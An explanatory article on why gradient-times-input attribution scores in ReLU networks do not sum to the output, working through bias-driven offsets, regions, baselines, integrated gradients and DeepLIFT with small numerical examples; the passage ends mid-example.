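# Bias terms in ReLU networks and why gradient-times-input scores do not sum to the output

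## ReLU networks, gradients and attribution scores

A ReLU network is a neural network whose layers alternate weighted sums with the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a function that passes a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one by zero. Networks of this kind classify images, text and DNA sequences, and people who build or rely on them often want to know which parts of an input led to a given output. One common method multiplies each input value by the derivative of the output with respect to that value. The products are cheap to compute and easy to draw as a heat map, but as a rule they do not add up to the output. The gap comes from the biases, which are constants that the network adds to its weighted sums. ("Bias" here always means such a constant, never prejudice or statistical error.)

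### Layers, logits and gradients

A layer multiplies a list of numbers a by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector of biases b, giving z = Wa + b. It then applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z) to every entry of z and passes the results to the next layer. Each entry of z, together with its ReLU, is a neuron, so each neuron has its own row of weights and its own bias. The last layer usually has no ReLU, so the outputs can be negative. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write a whole network as one nested formula of this kind. They point out that the formula also covers image networks, because rearranging the image into columns turns a convolution into a matrix multiplication, and average pooling is a linear map with equal weights.

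A function of the form "weights times input plus a constant" is affine, and it is strictly linear only if the constant is zero. Much of the literature calls both kinds of function "linear", as in "piecewise linear network", which makes the constant easy to forget.

The last layer of a classifier outputs one number per class, called the class score or logit, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. Attribution methods mostly work on the logits. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred logits when generating images typical of a class, because a class's probability can rise just because the scores of other classes fall. Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, adds that gradients of probabilities shrink when the classifier is nearly certain. The softmax is also a curved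 function, so the exact statements about biases that hold for a ReLU network's logits do not carry over to its probabilities.

The input x = (x1, …, xd) has d features, and f(x) is one chosen logit. The gradient g of f at x is the vector of partial derivatives, where g_i is the rate at which the logit changes when x_i changes and the other features stay fixed. One backward pass computes all d partial derivatives.

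### Gates and regions

The ReLU has slope 1 above zero and slope 0 below it. For a given input, each neuron is therefore either on and passes its weighted sum through unchanged, or off and outputs zero. This state, written as 1 or 0, is the neuron's gate. If all the gates are held fixed, each ReLU multiplies its input by 1 or 0. Each layer is then affine, and so is the whole network, because a composition of affine functions is affine. *REALM* (2026), which fits simpler models to trained networks, starts from this fact.

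A region is a set of inputs that share the same gates. Given the gates of the earlier layers, a neuron's weighted sum is an affine function of the input, so its gate confines the input to one side of a flat surface. A region is thus a convex body with flat sides. A network with n hidden neurons has at most 2^n gate patterns, though many of them may not occur for any input. Within one region the network computes exactly

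f(x) = g·x + o

where g·x is the sum of the products g_i x_i, g is the gradient, and o is a constant, the offset. This is the local affine map. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, built an explanation method, OpenBox, on it. They compute the classifier that the network applies throughout a region, and since all inputs in the region share it, they all receive the same explanation.

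Simonyan and colleagues motivated their gradient maps by a first-order Taylor expansion, in which the score near a given image is approximately w·I + b, where I is the image and w is the gradient. For a network of affine layers and ReLUs, the expansion is exact for every input in the region and fails only once some gate flips. Crossing into the next region generally changes both g and o, though the output itself does not jump.

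The gradient may not exist on the border, where some neuron's weighted sum is exactly zero. This is a minor problem. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) shows that such inputs lie within finitely many hyperplanes, which have no volume, and that the formula still returns the correct output there if one counts the neuron as off. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in a window, adds borders where two values tie, but the network is still affine between borders.

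Biases affect the regions as well as the constants. *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (2026) states that without biases the regions are cones, meaning that each contains every positive multiple of its points, and the maps are linear. The offset is then zero everywhere, but most networks in use have biases.

### What attribution scores are for

An attribution method gives each input feature a score meant to measure how much that feature contributed to the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) suggest in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that a doctor could use the scores to check which part of a scan led a network to predict a condition, and that a developer could use them to debug a model or extract rules from it. Scores for an image usually appear as a heat map over its pixels.

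Wang, Zhang and colleagues observe that infinitely many sets of scores are compatible with any prediction, because there are d scores and only one output. Researchers narrow the choice by specifying properties that good scores should have and by extending what already works for simpler models.

The difference between the gradient and gradient times input is simplest to see in a linear model. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) model an investor's capital after ten years as C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2, where x1 and x2 are the sums put into two investments. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an extra dollar adds far more to the final capital if it goes into the second investment. But if the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the final capital is $115,000, of which $105,000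 came from the first investment and $10,000 from the second. The first investment now ranks higher because gradient times input measures what the invested amounts produced, rather than the effect of a small change.

Gradient-times-input applies the same product to a network, giving feature i the score x_i · ∂f/∂x_i, or x_i g_i. Sundararajan and colleagues call it a reasonable starting point, since practitioners already inspect the products of coefficients and feature values when they debug linear models, and the gradient is the natural analogue of the coefficients. In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) found that multiplying by the input substantially improved gradient maps of images. They also interpreted the product as a first-order estimate of how much the output would change if the input were zero.

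Grabska-Barwińska trained a linear classifier of handwritten digits with all biases held at zero. In this classifier, the gradient-times-input scores of the pixels always add up exactly to the class score. For an image of a 3, nearly all of the digit's pixels have positive scores for the class "3", while for an image of a 6, most pixels have negative scores for the class "1".

### Completeness and its two targets

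This digit classifier has a property called completeness, which means that the scores sum to a stated target. The target can be either the output f(x) or the difference f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is a baseline, a reference input against which the method measures change. These two targets are easy to mix up. Wang, Zhang and colleagues put both into a single definition, joined by an "or". When the property goes by other names, such as "summation to delta", "efficiency" and "conservation", it is not always clear which target an author means.

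The baseline stands for the absence of whatever the scores are meant to credit. Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image for vision models and an all-zero embedding for text. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) also lists the average of the data, a sample from the training set and a blurred copy of the image as common choices. It shows how much the choice matters by applying integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, to the function x1·x2 at the input (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature gets 1/2. With a baseline of (1, 0), the second feature gets 1 and the first gets 0, because only the second differs from the baseline. Both sets of scores are complete, but they compare the input with different baselines.

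Requiring scores to sum to the output f(x) is stronger than requiring them to sum to the difference from a baseline output, f(x) − f(x′). Grabska-Barwińska points out that if a method's scores sum to the output at every input, subtracting the scores at x′ from those at x gives scores that sum to the difference. Scores that sum only to the difference leave f(x′) unassigned to any input. This matters little when f(x′) is close to zero, so Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to choose such a baseline.

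Some papers give "completeness" a broader meaning. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, require only that some function can recover the output from the scores and the input together. Armenta separates whether the scores sum to the output from whether they determine the local function. The narrow sense, in which the scores themselves must sum to the output, is the one that matters for biases.

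### The constant in a linear model

Adding a constant b to the linear model gives f(x) = w·x + b. The gradient is w at every input, whatever b is, so feature i gets the score w_i x_i. The scores sum to w·x, which is f(x) − b, so they sum to the output only if b is zero.

In the investment example, suppose the investor also receives a fixed $5,000 at the end of the ten years. The final capital rises to $120,000, but the scores are still $105,000 and $10,000, so their sum is $5,000 less than the output. This is not a failure of the method, since neither investment produced the extra money. Against a baseline of zero investment, the scores are complete, because f(0) is $5,000 and the difference f(x) − f(0) is $115,000, which equals their sum. For any linear model with a constant b, the scores meet the difference target for the zero baseline and miss the output target by b for every input.

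Srinivas and Fleuret point out that a linear model of d features has d + 1 parameters, so giving each feature one score leaves none for the bias b. A simple fix is to print b beside the scores. It is a single number that the model's author can look up among the parameters, and it is the same for every input.

### Why a deep network is harder

The same fix works for a ReLU network at any single input. The local affine map holds there, so the gradient-times-input scores sum to f(x) − o, and reporting o beside them accounts for the rest of the output. Armenta does this for all classes at once, in a table with one row per class. Each feature has a column for its gradient-times-input score, one more column holds the total contribution of the biases, and every row sums exactly to that class's logit.

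That last column is much harder to interpret than b was. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a network with one feature and one ReLU, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). For x below 1, the gate is on and f(x) = x, with an offset of 0. For x above 1, the gate is off and f(x) = 1, a constant. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the only feature has a score of 0 while the output is 1. The zero baseline doesn't help as it did in the linear model, because f(0) is 0 and the difference to explain is therefore also 1.

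The biases of this small network are the same on both sides of x = 1, but the constant changes. Unlike the constant in a linear model, a bias inside a ReLU adds to the offset only when its gate is on, and it also helps determine where the gate switches. Gradients give little information about either effect. Srinivas and Fleuret note that in a network with one hidden layer, the gradient stays the same after any change in the output bias or a small change in a hidden bias.

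Published descriptions of the constant can look contradictory. *Bias Also Matters* (Wang, Zhou and Bilmes, 2019) describes it as a scalar that results from the weights and biases of many layers and that attribution methods usually overlook. Srinivas and Fleuret write that a network's biases "cannot be collapsed to a constant scalar term like in linear models". That is correct for the network as a whole, because the constant generally varies between regions, but too strong for one fixed input, where o is exactly such a scalar. Even at one input, a reader cannot determine from o alone which of perhaps thousands of biases produced it, or whether any part of it should be attributed to the input features.

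A network small enough to work through by hand makes these questions concrete:

f(x1, x2) = 2 ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − ReLU(x1 − x2 + 3) + 0.5

The network has two features and two hidden neurons. The hidden biases are −1 and 3, the output bias is 0.5, and the output layer weights the two neurons by 2 and −1. At the input (2, 1), the weighted sums inside the ReLUs, including the biases, are 2 and 4, so the output is 2·2 − 4 + 0.5 = 0.5.

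The two ReLU terms happen to cancel at this input, so the output equals the output bias, 0.5. The constant to report with the scores of x1 and x2 is different, because the other two biases, −1 and 3, also contribute to it. What is this constant at (2, 1), and how much does each of the three biases contribute?

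## How active biases give each region its own constant

At (2, 1) both hidden neurons of the small network are on, so each ReLU returns its weighted sum unchanged, and the formula simplifies to

f(x1, x2) = 2(x1 + x2 − 1) − (x1 − x2 + 3) + 0.5 = x1 + 3x2 − 4.5

The gradient is (1, 3) and the offset is −4.5. Gradient-times-input gives x1 a score of 1·2 = 2 and x2 a score of 3·1 = 3. The scores sum to 5, and adding the offset gives the output, 0.5. The first hidden bias contributes 2·(−1) = −2 to the offset, the second contributes −1·3 = −3, and the output bias contributes 0.5.

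### The four regions of the small network

The first neuron is on where x1 + x2 is greater than 1, and the second where x1 − x2 is greater than −3. All four combinations occur somewhere in the plane. Replacing each ReLU by its weighted sum if it is on, and by zero if it is off, gives four affine functions:

| Neurons on | Gradient g | Offset o | Example input | Scores of x1 and x2 | Sum of scores | Output |
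|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | (1, 3) | −4.5 | (2, 1) | 2 and 3 | 5 | 0.5 |
| First only | (2, 2) | −1.5 | (−1, 4) | −2 and 8 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Second only | (−1, 1) | −2.5 | (−1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0.5 | (−3, 1) | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The three biases are the same in every row, but the offset ranges from −4.5 to 0.5. The hidden bias of 3 lowers the offset whenever its neuron is active, because the output layer multiplies that neuron by −1. At (−1, 1) both features have positive scores, so a heat map would show only support for the class even though the logit is negative. The inputs (2, 1) and (−3, 1) have the same output, but their scores sum to 5 and 0, respectively.

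In the last row the network is a constant function, so no small change to either feature affects the output. If features with no influence must get a score of zero, the scores sum to zero, and no method can also divide the whole output of 0.5 among the features. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, show more generally that requiring completeness without a baseline leads to a contradiction.

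### The formula for any depth

For deeper networks, it helps to write the gates as matrices. Let D1 be the diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are the gates of the first hidden layer. Multiplying that layer's weighted sums z1 by D1 keeps the entries for neurons that are on and sets the others to zero, just as the ReLU does. So ReLU(z1) = D1 z1, and the same holds for every later layer with its own matrix. These matrices depend on the input, but they are the same for all inputs in a region.

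In a network with two hidden layers, the first one outputs

h1 = D1(W1 x + b1)

The second takes h1 as its input and outputs

h2 = D2(W2 h1 + b2) = D2 W2 D1 W1 x + D2 W2 D1 b1 + D2 b2

The output layer multiplies h2 by W3, which has a single row because f is a single logit, and adds the output bias b3. Collecting the terms that contain x and those that do not gives

g = W3 D2 W2 D1 W1

o = W3 D2 W2 D1 b1 + W3 D2 b2 + b3

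Each further layer adds one weight matrix and one gate matrix to the products and one more term to the offset. With L hidden layers, the biases of layer l enter the offset as

W(L+1) D(L) W(L) … W(l+1) D(l) b(l)

and the offset is the sum of these terms over all hidden layers, plus the output bias. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, derive both formulas this way, and so do Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*. Wang and colleagues absorb the gates into the weights and biases, which gives each input its own set of "effective" parameters, but they too keep the last bias as a separate term.

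It is worth checking which biases a formula includes before copying it into code. *Generating Attribution Maps with Disentangled Masked Backpropagation* (Ruiz, Agudo and Moreno-Noguer, 2021) uses a network without an output bias, and its layer-by-layer sum stops one layer early, so it also omits the biases of the last hidden layer. The paper's equivalent formula in terms of derivatives includes those biases.

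### Which biases count

Each hidden layer's term contains the gate matrices of that layer and all later layers. A hidden bias therefore contributes to the constant only if its neuron is active and a chain of active neurons links that neuron to the output. To get the bias's multiplier, multiply the weights along each such chain and sum the products. The output bias has no gate after it, so it is always added in full.

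A network with one neuron in each of two hidden layers shows both conditions:

f(x) = 4 ReLU(3 ReLU(x + 2) − 5) + 1

At x = 1, the first neuron outputs 3, the second outputs 3·3 − 5 = 4, and the network outputs 17. Both neurons are on, so the gradient is 4·3 = 12. The offset is 12·2 + 4·(−5) + 1 = 5, which gives 12·1 + 5 = 17. The first bias, 2, adds 24 to the offset because the later weights multiply it by 12. At x = −1, the first neuron is still on and outputs 1, but the second is off because its input is 3·1 − 5 = −2. The first bias then adds nothing, even though its neuron is on, and the offset is just the output bias of 1.

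If a whole layer is off, no signal from earlier layers reaches the output. Sudjianto and colleagues point out that the output is then constant throughout the region and depends only on biases. Their example has two features, a first hidden layer of two neurons without biases, and a second hidden layer of four neurons that each have a bias of −0.3. Where both first-layer neurons are off, each second-layer neuron receives only its negative bias, so all four are off too and the network's output equals its output bias.

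In the neighbouring part of the plane, only the first of the two first-layer neurons is on. The second layer multiplies that neuron's output by 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. As the output grows from zero, the four second-layer neurons switch on one after another, at 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2, which divides this part of the plane into five regions. Each neuron adds −0.3 times its output weight to the offset when it switches on, so the five regions have up to five different offsets. Because the neurons switch on in a fixed order, many gate patterns never occur. For instance, the third second-layer neuron cannot be on here while the first is off. Six hidden neurons have 64 conceivable gate patterns, but Sudjianto and colleagues count only 22 regions.

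An off neuron's bias still helps determine where the region ends. In the small network at (−1, 1), the first neuron is off because its weighted sum, including the bias, is −1. Raising its bias from −1 to −0.5 changes neither the output nor the scores at that input. Raising it to 1 switches the neuron on, which changes both the gradient and the offset.

### Pooling and skip connections

The same argument covers convolution and average pooling, because both multiply by a fixed matrix. Max pooling multiplies by a matrix that depends on the input. This matrix has one row per window, with a 1 at the position of the window's largest value and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by it adds no constant, so it enters the products the same way a gate matrix does. With max pooling, a bias can drop out even when its neuron is on, because another neuron in the window has a larger value.

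Suppose a network computes f(x1, x2) = max(ReLU(x1 + 1), ReLU(x2 + 2)). At (3, 1) the two neurons output 4 and 3. The max selects the first, so f is x1 + 1 near this input and the offset is 1. At (1, 3) they output 2 and 5, so f is x2 + 2 and the offset is 2. Both neurons are on at both inputs, so the offset changes only because the max selects a different neuron. A region of a network with max pooling is therefore a set of inputs with the same ReLU gates and the same max-pooling selections.

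A skip connection copies the input of a block of layers and adds it to the block's output. If the block has one hidden layer and receives h, it outputs

h + W2 D1(W1 h + b1) + b2 = (I + W2 D1 W1) h + W2 D1 b1 + b2

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The result is again a matrix times h plus a constant. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, fit skip connections into the ordinary layer formula in a similar way, by appending an identity matrix to a layer's weights so that its input passes on to later layers.

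Because of the identity term, h passes through the block even if every hidden neuron in the block is off, and so does whatever the biases of earlier layers added to h. Sudjianto and colleagues' observation about a layer that is entirely off therefore holds for plain chains of layers but not for networks with skip connections. Many residual networks apply another ReLU after the addition, and its gates multiply the whole sum.

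Hein and colleagues list fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, skip connections, and average and max pooling as parts that keep a network continuous and piecewise affine. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) gives the same list. Hein and colleagues also allow the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small number α instead of replacing them with zero. Its gate matrix contains α where the ordinary ReLU's has 0, so the bias of an "off" neuron still contributes, multiplied by α.

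### Computing the offset by subtraction

For each of these architectures, the gradient-times-input scores sum to the output minus the offset. The scores involve no approximation. Grabska-Barwińska calls them exact elements of the network's computation and says the biases' contributions must be added to recover the class score.

Nobody has to multiply out the matrices to find the offset. Chen, Saporta and colleagues (2019), in *Delving Deep into Interpreting Neural Nets with Piece-Wise Affine Representation*, run the network forward to get f(x), run one backward pass to get g, and subtract:

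o = f(x) − g·x

At (2, 1), the offset is 0.5 − 5 = −4.5. Gradient-times-input already requires the backward pass, so computing the offset takes only one extra sum and one subtraction.

Chen and colleagues describe the split into scores and offset as exact and unique. The split is unique because a region contains a small ball around any input in its interior, and two affine functions that agree on a ball have the same gradient and constant. The uniqueness of the local gradient and constant does not imply that x_i g_i is the only sensible measure of what feature i contributed.

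Because the offset is calculated as the output minus g·x, adding it to the scores always gives the output. This holds even if the gradient is wrong, since any error in g·x ends up in the offset, so comparing the total with the output doesn't test the code. A better test is to calculate the offset again at a second input with the same gates. At (3, 1) the small network outputs 1.5 and the scores are 3 and 3, so the offset is 1.5 − 6 = −4.5 again. If the two offsets differ by more than rounding error, either the gradient is wrong or the function is not affine between the two inputs.

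Chen and colleagues also apply the decomposition to intermediate layers, because the rest of the network is a piecewise affine function of any layer's output. The offset then contains only the biases after that layer. In the small network at (2, 1), the hidden neurons output 2 and 4, and the derivatives of f with respect to these are 2 and −1. The products, 4 and −4, cancel, and the offset is 0.5. The same output has an offset of −4.5 when the scores are computed for the input features. Both offsets are correct, so a reported offset means little unless the report names the layer the scores came from.

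Chen and colleagues' interpretation of the offset is less secure than the calculation. They call the offset a kind of "prior knowledge" shared by all inputs in a region, and argue that a larger one makes the score more robust to small perturbations. Within a region, however, a small change in the input changes the output by g times that change regardless of the offset, so the output is stable only if the gradient is small. At (2, 1) the offset is nine times as large as the output, but raising x2 by 0.1 still raises the output from 0.5 to 0.8.

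### Without biases the scores sum to the output

If all biases are zero, every term of the offset is zero, so the scores sum to the output in every region. Another proof avoids the matrices and uses positive homogeneity, which means that multiplying the input by any positive number multiplies the output by the same number.

The ReLU has this property, since multiplying z by a positive number does not change its sign, so ReLU(az) = a ReLU(z). A layer without biases has it too, because W(ah) = a Wh. If the input grows by a factor a, then so do the outputs of the first layer, and hence those of the second, and so on up to the logit:

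f(ax) = a f(x) for every a > 0

Now differentiate both sides with respect to a. By the chain rule, the left side gives the gradient at ax, multiplied by x and summed over the features. The right side gives f(x). Setting a = 1 yields

g·x = f(x)

Euler's identity for homogeneous functions states that f(x) = g·x, where g is the gradient of f at x. Srinivas and Fleuret prove it for homogeneous ReLU networks by enlarging the input by a factor of 1 + ε, where ε is very small. The output rises by ε f(x) because the network is homogeneous, and by ε g·x because g is the gradient, so the two must be equal.

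Hesse and colleagues extend the homogeneity proof to average pooling, max pooling and every activation function with two straight pieces that meet at zero. Max pooling qualifies because multiplying all values in a window by the same positive number does not change which one is largest. Their simplest counterexample with a bias is the linear model F(x) = ax + b, where multiplying the input by zero gives F(0) = b but multiplying the output by zero gives 0. A network without biases must output zero for an all-zero input.

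If f(ax) = aᵏ f(x) for all a > 0, Euler's identity gives g·x = k f(x), where g is the gradient. The gradient-times-input scores therefore sum to the output only when k = 1, as in bias-free ReLU networks. For the function x1·x2, k = 2, and the scores at (1, 1) are 1 and 1, which sum to twice the output.

Conversely, if gradient-times-input scores sum to the output at every input, the network f must be positively homogeneous. Under this condition, the slope of f along the ray from zero through x is f(tx)/t at the point tx. The only functions of t with this property are multiples of t, so f(tx) = t f(x). A network with biases can still have an offset of zero in some regions, because its biases may cancel there.

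At (2, 1), setting the three biases of the small network to zero leaves both neurons on. The gradient is still (1, 3) and the scores are still 2 and 3, but the output is now 5, the sum of the scores. However, gradient-times-input on the original network does not always give the scores of the network without biases. At (1, −0.5), the original network has only its second neuron on, and the scores are −1 and −0.5. Without biases, both neurons are on at that input, and the scores are 1 and −1.5. Because deleting the biases of a trained network changes its function and can change the scores, people who want a homogeneous network usually train it without biases.

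### Cones and polyhedra

Positive homogeneity also explains the shape of the regions in a bias-free network. Multiplying an input x by a positive number multiplies every weighted sum by that number, so no weighted sum changes sign and all gates stay the same. A region that contains x therefore contains every positive multiple of x, which makes it a cone with its tip at the all-zero input.

With biases, the boundary of a neuron's gate no longer has to pass through zero. Each region is then a polyhedron, a convex shape with flat sides, and may be bounded. In the small network, the boundaries x1 + x2 = 1 and x1 − x2 = −3 cross at (−1, 2), so the four regions are wedges that meet there instead of at zero. A third neuron whose gate switches at x2 = 0 would close off a triangle with corners (−3, 0), (1, 0) and (−1, 2). A cone can't have this shape because it extends to infinity.

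Wang and colleagues illustrate the relation between cones and polyhedra by treating the constant 1 that multiplies every bias as an extra input s. The network is then positively homogeneous in x and s together, and its regions in the larger space are cones. The original inputs are the points where s = 1, which form a flat slice through these cones. Because the cones have flat sides, the slice of each one is a polyhedron.

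The same device gives another expression for the offset. Euler's identity for the enlarged network states that g·x plus s times the derivative with respect to s equals the output. At s = 1, the offset is therefore the derivative of the output with respect to a common factor that multiplies all biases. With this factor the small network becomes

2 ReLU(x1 + x2 − s) − ReLU(x1 − x2 + 3s) + 0.5s

and its derivative with respect to s at (2, 1) and s = 1 is −2 − 3 + 0.5 = −4.5. Srinivas and Fleuret give every bias an extra input of its own, which divides the offset among the individual biases.

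At the start of the ray t·(2, 1), where t = 0, both scores are zero and the offset makes up the whole output of −2.5. The first neuron switches on at t = 1/3, after which the output is 5t − 4.5. At t = 100 the scores sum to 500 and the output is 495.5, so the gap is still 4.5, but that is less than one percent of the output. Hein and colleagues prove that every ray from zero eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on the offset is fixed, while g·x, unless it is zero, grows in proportion to the distance from zero. They use this to show that ReLU classifiers give some class a probability close to 1 far from the training data in almost every direction.

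### What happens at a boundary

The ray crosses a boundary at t = 1/3, where the input is (2/3, 1/3). Just before the boundary, only the second neuron is on, the gradient is (−1, 1), the scores are about −2/3 and 1/3, and the offset is −2.5. Just after it, both neurons are on, the gradient is (1, 3), the scores are about 2/3 and 1, and the offset is −4.5. The sum of the scores rises by 2 and the offset falls by 2, so the output is about −2.83 on both sides.

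The two jumps always cancel. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum near the boundary is v·x + c, where v and c include the effect of all earlier layers, and the network's output changes by m for each unit of the neuron's output. When the neuron switches on, g changes by m v and o changes by m c. Together these change the network's output by m(v·x + c), which is zero on the boundary. In the small network, v is (1, 1), c is −1 and m is 2, so the gradient changes by (2, 2) and the offset by −2.

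Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, show how misleading this can be with a single neuron, ReLU(x − 10). At x = 9.99 the neuron is off, and the output, the score and the offset are all zero. At x = 10.01 the output is 0.01, but x receives a score of 10.01 and the bias contributes −10. Increasing the input by 0.02 therefore raises the score from zero to 1,001 times the output.

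Shrikumar and colleagues attribute such discontinuities to the bias terms. This is correct for this neuron and for the sum of the scores in general, because without biases the sum equals the output, which never jumps. Individual scores can still jump, so a heat map can change abruptly even in a network without biases. For example, ReLU(x1 − x2) has no bias, but near the input (5, 5) its two scores are about 5 and −5 if x1 is slightly larger than x2, and both are zero if x1 is slightly smaller.

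In Sundararajan and colleagues' function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the neuron switches off when x reaches 1. The hidden bias then stops cancelling the output bias, so the offset rises from 0 to 1 while the score of x falls from 1 to 0. At x = 2, the score of x is 0 and the output bias accounts for the entire output. This is called saturation because the output has reached its maximum and increasing x further has no effect.

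Shrikumar and colleagues use a two-feature version, 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), that is even harder to explain. At (1, 1) the neuron is off, so both features score zero and the offset is 1. Removing one feature at a time also shows no effect, because the output stays at 1 until both features are set to zero, when it drops to 0. The offset is constant within the region, but the input is in that region only because at least one feature is large enough to switch the neuron off.

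## Baselines, shifted inputs and the limits of input-only scores

Subtracting the output at a baseline cancels the constant of a linear model, but the constant of a ReLU network varies between regions. If the input and the baseline lie in different regions, the subtraction leaves the difference between their constants, which the scores omit.

### What subtracting a baseline leaves over

Take (0, 0) as the baseline for the small network

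f(x1, x2) = 2 ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − ReLU(x1 − x2 + 3) + 0.5

At the baseline (0, 0), only the second neuron is on and the output is −2.5. The output at (2, 1) is 0.5, so the difference to explain is 3. The gradient-times-input scores at (2, 1) are 2 and 3, which sum to 5. The offset changes by −2, from −2.5 at the baseline to −4.5 at the input, which accounts for the difference between the scores' sum of 5 and the output change of 3.

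For a baseline x′ other than zero, the natural score is the gradient times the difference, g_i(x_i − x′_i). If g′ and o′ are the gradient and offset at the baseline, these scores miss the difference in outputs by

f(x) − f(x′) − g·(x − x′) = (o − o′) + (g − g′)·x′

The right side is the error from applying the input's local affine map at the baseline. It is zero if the input and baseline lie in the same region. For example, with the baseline (1, 1), the scores 1 and 0 sum to 1, and the output rises by 1, from −0.5 to 0.5. With the baseline (0, −1), where the first neuron is off, the scores 2 and 6 sum to 8, but the output rises by only 4. Half of this gap of −4 comes from the change of offset and half from the change of gradient.

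### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients scores each feature by multiplying x_i − x′_i by the average of ∂f/∂x_i along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. By the chain rule, the output's rate of change along this line is the sum of each partial derivative times the rate at which its feature changes. Integrating each term gives that feature's score, and integrating the whole sum gives f(x) − f(x′), so the scores always sum to this difference.

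On the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1), the first neuron switches on after one third of the way. The gradient is (−1, 1) before that point and (1, 3) after it, which gives the scores

x1: 2 · (1/3 · (−1) + 2/3 · 1) = 2/3

x2: 1 · (1/3 · 1 + 2/3 · 3) = 7/3

The integrated gradients scores sum to 3, as they should. They are lower than the gradient-times-input scores by 4/3 for x1 and 2/3 for x2, which are exactly the amounts by which the gradient-times-input scores jump at the boundary. Along a ray from zero, both methods' scores grow at the same rate between boundaries, but integrated gradients leaves out the jumps. It therefore divides the offset's change of −2 between the two features. The baseline's own offset of −2.5 is still assigned to neither.

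The drawback is that the scores now depend on more than the local affine map. At (3, 1) both neurons are still on and the gradient is still (1, 3), but the first neuron switches on a quarter of the way along the line, and the scores become 3/2 and 5/2. Moving from (2, 1) to (3, 1) changes only x1 and raises the output by 1, but integrated gradients attributes 5/6 of the rise to x1 and 1/6 to x2.

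The scores also depend on the baseline, even between baselines with the same output. The network outputs −2.5 at (2, 0) as well as at (0, 0), so the difference to explain is 3 in both cases. With (2, 0) as the baseline, x1 gets 0 and x2 gets 3, because only x2 differs from the baseline. Sarpong and Commey cite image experiments in which scores from a zero baseline and a mean baseline can disagree in sign for most features.

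Following the advice to pick a baseline with an output near zero makes the scores sum to nearly f(x), but it doesn't determine how that sum is divided between the inputs. The small network outputs exactly zero at both (1.5, 1) and (2, 5/6), yet using the first as the baseline gives the whole output of 0.5 to x1, while using the second gives it all to x2. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves call a near-zero output only one requirement of a good baseline.

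The argument for integrating gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input rests on a theorem from the economics of cost sharing. Only path methods, which integrate gradients along some path, always satisfy four conditions: completeness for the baseline, linearity in the model, a zero score for any feature the function ignores, and equal scores for networks that compute the same function. Among single paths, only the straight line also treats interchangeable features alike. This argument determines the path once the baseline is given, but not which baseline to use.

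Averaging over several paths would also satisfy all these conditions. For min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) with a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives x1 the whole output of 1. Switching the features from baseline to input one at a time, and averaging over both orders, gives each feature 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. Biases don't cause the disagreement, since x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2) computes the minimum without them.

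### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, needs no integral. It runs the network on the input and on a reference, which serves as the baseline, and records how much every neuron differs between the two runs. The bias cancels from the difference in a weighted sum, so each input contributes its weight times its own change. At a ReLU, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule replaces the gate with the change in the ReLU's output divided by the change in its weighted sum. One backward pass combines the weights and these ratios as backpropagation combines derivatives.

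In the small network with the reference (0, 0), the first neuron's weighted sum rises from −1 to 2 and its output from 0 to 2, so its multiplier is 2/3. The second neuron's weighted sum and output both rise from 3 to 4, so its multiplier is 1. The scores are

x1: 2 · (2 · 2/3 − 1) = 2/3

x2: 1 · (2 · 2/3 + 1) = 7/3

These equal the integrated gradients. With one hidden layer the two methods always agree, because each neuron's weighted sum changes at a constant rate along the line, and the multiplier is the fraction of that change that occurs while the neuron is on.

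DeepLIFT doesn't score biases, but they affect its multipliers. Without its bias of −1, the first neuron would have a multiplier of 1. Shrikumar and colleagues use the neuron ReLU(x − 10), with a reference of 0, to show how DeepLIFT avoids the jump in the gradient-times-input score at x = 10. At x = 10.01, the weighted sum is 10.01 above its reference value and the output is 0.01 above its own, so DeepLIFT gives x a score of 0.01, while gradient-times-input gives it 10.01.

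In deeper networks, DeepLIFT's scores can depend on where a bias sits. The following two networks have the same output for every input:

ReLU(ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2) − 2)

ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 2) − ReLU(x2))

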